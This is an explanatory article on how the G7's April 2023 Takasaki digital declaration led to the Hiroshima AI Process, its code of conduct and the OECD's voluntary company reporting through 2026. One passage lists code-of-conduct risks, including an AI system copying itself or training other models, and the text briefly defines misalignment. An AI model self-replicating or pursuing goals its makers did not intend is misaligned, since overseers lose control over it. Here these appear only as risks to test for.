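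The G7 can't take all the credit for this, because the OECD had already begun such comparisons when the ministers commended its "work to date" in April 2023. The OECD also continued the work after the comparison of frameworks. Its later guidance on responsible AI explains how terms differ between frameworks, and finds that the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework, a guide from Southeast Asian countries and a Council of Europe convention all define an AI system in much the same way as the OECD.

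The ministers wanted more developing and emerging economies to adopt the OECD AI Principles. Most of the G7's later outreach went through the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks on generative AI that the leaders set up three weeks after Takasaki. By August 2026, a group of countries supporting that process had 69 national members and the EU, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The ministers' plan aimed to have countries put the OECD principles into practice, which joining the group does not achieve by itself. During its 2024 G7 presidency, Italy also launched a hub to help African countries adopt AI and expand their computing infrastructure.

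### AI law and the G7's language in 2026

The EU, Japan and the United States still regulate AI differently. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has since moved to amend it through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use and contains no penalties. In the United States, the White House has a National Policy Framework for AI, and states had more than 100 AI bills in 2026, according to the consultancy G&A Institute. The consultancy describes the result as fragmented and difficult for global companies to navigate, the problem that interoperability was meant to solve.

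The G7 used the term "risk-based" in its AI texts until at least December 2025, when ministers meeting in Montréal recommended "sector-specific and risk-based approaches" as a way to increase trust in AI (G7, 2025). In the G7 declaration of 29 May 2026, ministers call for a "pro-innovation approach" to AI's risks and use neither "risk-based" nor "interoperability". "Risk-based" appears only in a companion G7 paper on protecting minors online, where it describes methods of checking users' ages.

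No public account explains the change. Two days before the 2026 meeting, French officials told reporters that the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players" (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*). This unwillingness may have made any language about regulation harder to agree on, although the officials did not mention these two terms.

The idea behind interoperability survived in different wording. As well as comparability, the ministers want "coherence across AI risk assessment, reporting and mitigation assessment approaches", and they see companies' voluntary reports under the Hiroshima AI Process as a way to achieve it. In the Yomiuri's account of the 2023 draft, "coherent" described the governments' own rules.

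The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to 春夏冬, the French chair's statement called for a coordinated and converging approach to understanding these models' risks and sharing information about incidents. It also suggested a possible high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, but the ministers did not decide to create one.

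## Generative AI: from a plan for talks to the Hiroshima AI Process

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following April it had become the fastest-growing app in history, according to the Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Italy took it offline in March to investigate a possible breach of personal data rules, and other European privacy regulators then opened their own inquiries. On 27 April, EU lawmakers agreed on draft rules that covered generative AI. Italy lifted its ban on 28 April, and the Takasaki meeting began on 29 April.

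Talk of ChatGPT dominated the meeting, according to the Yomiuri story in Asia News Network. A source who was there told the paper that every minister had spoken about AI, and a participant called the discussions "very intense". But the declaration doesn't mention ChatGPT, and only paragraph 47 is about generative AI.

### The three sentences of paragraph 47

In the first sentence, the G7 ministers "recognise the need to take stock" of the opportunities and problems generative AI brings. Taking stock means identifying the issues before deciding what to do about them. The ministers want to do this "in the near term", which could mean a month or a year, and to "continue promoting safety and trust".

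In the second sentence, the ministers "plan to convene future G7 discussions on generative AI", which "could include" five topics: governance, intellectual property (including copyright), transparency, disinformation (including manipulation by foreign powers) and responsible use. The word "could" means they did not commit to discussing any of the five.

In the third sentence, the ministers suggest that the OECD consider analysing the effects of new policies and that the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) run practical projects.

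The paragraph contains no rule or date and doesn't mention developers, so it didn't require OpenAI to change anything about ChatGPT.

The five topics do not include privacy, although it was the reason for Italy's ban. The list is open-ended, so the ministers could still have discussed it. They may have preferred to leave the subject to the G7's data protection authorities, which have their own roundtable and later issued a statement on generative AI.

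### What ministers and ministries said about it

The ministers' public remarks were more urgent than the declaration. Jean-Noël Barrot of France told Reuters that pausing AI development was "not the right response". Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission said, "Now everyone has AI at their fingertips," and expected the EU's law to include duties to label AI-generated images or music. Takeaki Matsumoto, Japan's communications minister, called it urgent to discuss generative AI. None of them proposed that the G7 itself impose restrictions.

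Taro Kono, Japan's digital minister, warned that generative AI produces fake news if the data behind it is false. False data is only part of the problem, since a propagandist can also get false articles from a model trained on accurate data. But the warning suited Kono's main project, "data free flow with trust", Japan's plan for moving data across borders with safeguards. *April 30th Press Conference*, Kono's published closing statement, is mostly about this plan and a new international body to carry it out. It mentions generative AI near the end, as a reason the data project is "more important than ever".

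The two other host ministries also summarised the meeting differently. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported a plan to hold talks on generative AI "as soon as possible", a phrase that does not appear in paragraph 47. METI, the industry ministry, listed only the AI action plan under AI and left out the talks. Each ministry probably emphasised its own priorities. Matsumoto's ministry went on to host the next ministerial meeting on generative AI, while METI had focused on agile governance. The Japan Times reported that the ministers had called for "speeding up discussions", which is closer to Matsumoto's remarks than to the adopted text.

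### The leaders' version, three weeks later

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. Paragraph 38 of the G7 (2023) leaders' communiqué, dated 20 May, repeats much of the ministers' paragraph with several changes.

| Point | Ministers, 30 April | Leaders, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| When to take stock | "in the near term" | "immediately" |
| Safety | "continue promoting safety and trust" | Not in the passage on generative AI |
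| Talks | "plan to convene future G7 discussions" | "task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process" |
| Forum | None named | "a G7 working group" |
| Deadline | None | "by the end of this year" |
| Topics | Five that the talks "could include" | The same five, in the same order, still with "could include" |
| False information | "disinformation, including foreign information manipulation" | "foreign information manipulation, including disinformation" |
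| OECD and GPAI | Analysis and practical projects | The same, plus cooperation on the process itself |

The leaders turned the ministers' stated intention into an instruction with a deadline, which made it much harder for the ministers to let the plan lapse.

The new wording on false information narrows the topic if read literally, because a domestic hoax is not foreign manipulation. The change had no lasting effect, since the ministers returned to the broader wording in September.

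The leaders also edited the ministers' wording on standards, dropping the description of standards-making as "private sector-led" and adding that work on AI standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Both changes suited the European Union, which was writing such a framework. The leaders "welcome" the AI action plan, while Digital Policy Alert's record of the summit uses the stronger verb "adopted".

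### From talks to a code of conduct

The OECD did the stocktaking in July and August, using contributions from the G7 working group. The ministers then met online on 7 September, in a session scheduled for one hour (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting*, 2023). In their statement (G7, 2023), they list the main concerns the OECD found, including privacy, fairness, security and safety, which were not on the Takasaki list. They also promise a code of conduct for developers and give ten draft principles for it. They say only that they will "continue to consider" copyright and data protection.

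By then the subject had widened from generative AI to "advanced AI systems". On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The two documents have the same eleven headings, but the code gives more detail under each. For example, it says developers should test systems before and after release, protect them against theft and publish their policies for managing risk. The eleventh heading covers personal data and intellectual property, which the ministers had left open in September.

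The code also covers dangers that the ministers had not listed at Takasaki, which come from what a system might be capable of doing. Under the code, developers should examine whether a system could make it easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, whether it could help attack computer networks, and whether it could copy itself or train other models. Most of the topics in paragraph 47 concern what goes into a chatbot and what people do with the output.

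The code turns two general ideas from Takasaki into expectations of companies. It repeats the four principles of paragraph 34 and that paragraph's phrase about the opportunities of innovation, and states that organisations developing AI should respect the principles. These organisations should also act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, as the governments had committed to do in the English text of the declaration.

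The code remains "voluntary guidance". The G7 describes it as something for organisations to follow while governments work on more lasting rules. Each country may apply the code in its own way.

In their G7 (2023) statement of 30 October, the leaders told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year. On 1 December the ministers endorsed the framework, which combines the OECD's report, the principles, the code and a set of joint projects. Their G7 (2023) statement that day extends the principles to everyone involved with AI, including users, and adds a twelfth principle on responsible use. The ministers planned to recruit more governments and companies and to develop ways to monitor whether developers follow the code.

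### How the five topics fared

The table scores each Takasaki topic by what the G7 had produced on it by the end of 2023. "Strong" means the G7 asked developers for specific steps, "medium" means the steps were specific but covered only part of the problem, and "weak" means the text offers little beyond general encouragement. All the steps are voluntary.

| Topic in paragraph 47 | What it received | Score |
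|---|---|---|
| Governance | A code with eleven actions and a plan to monitor its use | Strong |
| Transparency | Public reports on all significant new releases, including test results and limitations | Strong |
| Disinformation | Testing for the risk, watermarks "where technically feasible", research and an international contest for new ideas | Medium |
| Responsible use | A twelfth principle, on digital literacy and sharing information about risks | Weak |
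| Intellectual property | Encouragement to adopt "appropriate safeguards" | Weak |

Watermarks are signals in a text or image that identify it as AI-generated. They help when the developer adds them, but a propagandist can choose a model from a company that doesn't. The Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI was a contest organised by the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO and others to find and test ways of countering disinformation. The ministers also expected projects from a new GPAI centre in Tokyo. The ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025) covers the centre's establishment.

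Intellectual property got the weakest treatment, although it was one of the main public complaints about generative AI in 2023. Under the code, organisations should comply with applicable law, so a novelist whose books a company used to train a model still depends on the country's copyright rules, as before Takasaki. The code includes no recommendation that the company ask permission, pay or disclose which books it used.

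### Companies report on themselves

After its ministers met in Italy in March 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD ran a pilot and launched a public questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from how an organisation identifies risks to how it labels AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

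Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025. The OECD relaunched the scheme in mid-2026 with a simpler form, and 31 more reports arrived between June and September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Four more followed in November, according to the OECD's list of submissions. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, as did several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. Ten French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP, reported in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency; none had reported in 2025. The list does not include Meta, xAI, the French AI developer Mistral or any Chinese company. Amazon reported in 2025 but had not filed an update by late November 2026.

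Most of the reports describe how an organisation manages risk in general. The OECD's analysis of the first round (2025) found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The 2026 form also includes questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents. Of these, 20 described specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight said they assess the whole system, including the model and the tools and data an agent can reach.

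Outside researchers found the reports useful but hard to check. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 reports from the first round, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of them. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and they rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether their safety measures worked. This was partly because many of the questions asked whether an organisation did something, but not how. Large developers often linked to their own policy documents instead of answering directly.

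It was also unclear whom the reports were for. In *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) drew on interviews with 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese. The audiences they identified included international bodies, regulators and business customers, who need different information. Participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Their reluctance is understandable, but if readers have no way to compare reports, a careful company gains little advantage over a careless one whose report is well written.

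The 2026 form combines tick-boxes with written answers, which makes organisations' submissions easier to compare. The OECD does not review or verify them, and taking part does not certify that a company complies with the code. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, call the scheme "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

Outside the scheme, Saeri and colleagues also examined the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies state which risks they face and which measures address each one. That would make it easier to notice when a company had left out a serious risk, which a description of its procedures can hide.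 Such omissions matter to the G7 because in May 2026 its ministers were still relying on the scheme's voluntary reports to bring approaches to AI risk closer together.

### How much Takasaki contributed

The main reason to treat Takasaki as the start of the Hiroshima AI Process is that the leaders adopted the ministers' five topics in the same order, along with the tasks for the OECD and GPAI. In September the ministers also said their work built on the April discussions, and Digital Policy Alert lists 30 April and 20 May as stages of a single policy change.

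There is also good evidence that the leaders would have taken up the subject anyway. On the day the ministers' meeting ended, Reuters reported that Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, would discuss AI rules with other leaders at Hiroshima. Pressure grew in the week of the summit, when OpenAI's chief executive told US lawmakers that regulating AI was essential, as Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) noted. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *G7 summit calls for international AI standards* quoted a speaker as saying the topic was "very much seizing the attention of leaders". Even Matsumoto's ministry, which had stressed the planned talks in April, wrote in September that the process began in May and built on the summit's results.

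The matching wording in the two texts doesn't show that the ministers persuaded the leaders of anything, because Japan chaired both meetings and its officials probably carried the wording from one draft to the next. The leaders would probably have launched some kind of talks on generative AI without Takasaki. The ministers' meeting gave them a list of topics that every G7 member had already accepted, which must have saved time given the December deadline. The leaders gave the process its name, working group and deadline. The code of conduct came later, and neither paragraph 47 nor the leaders' communiqué mentions one.
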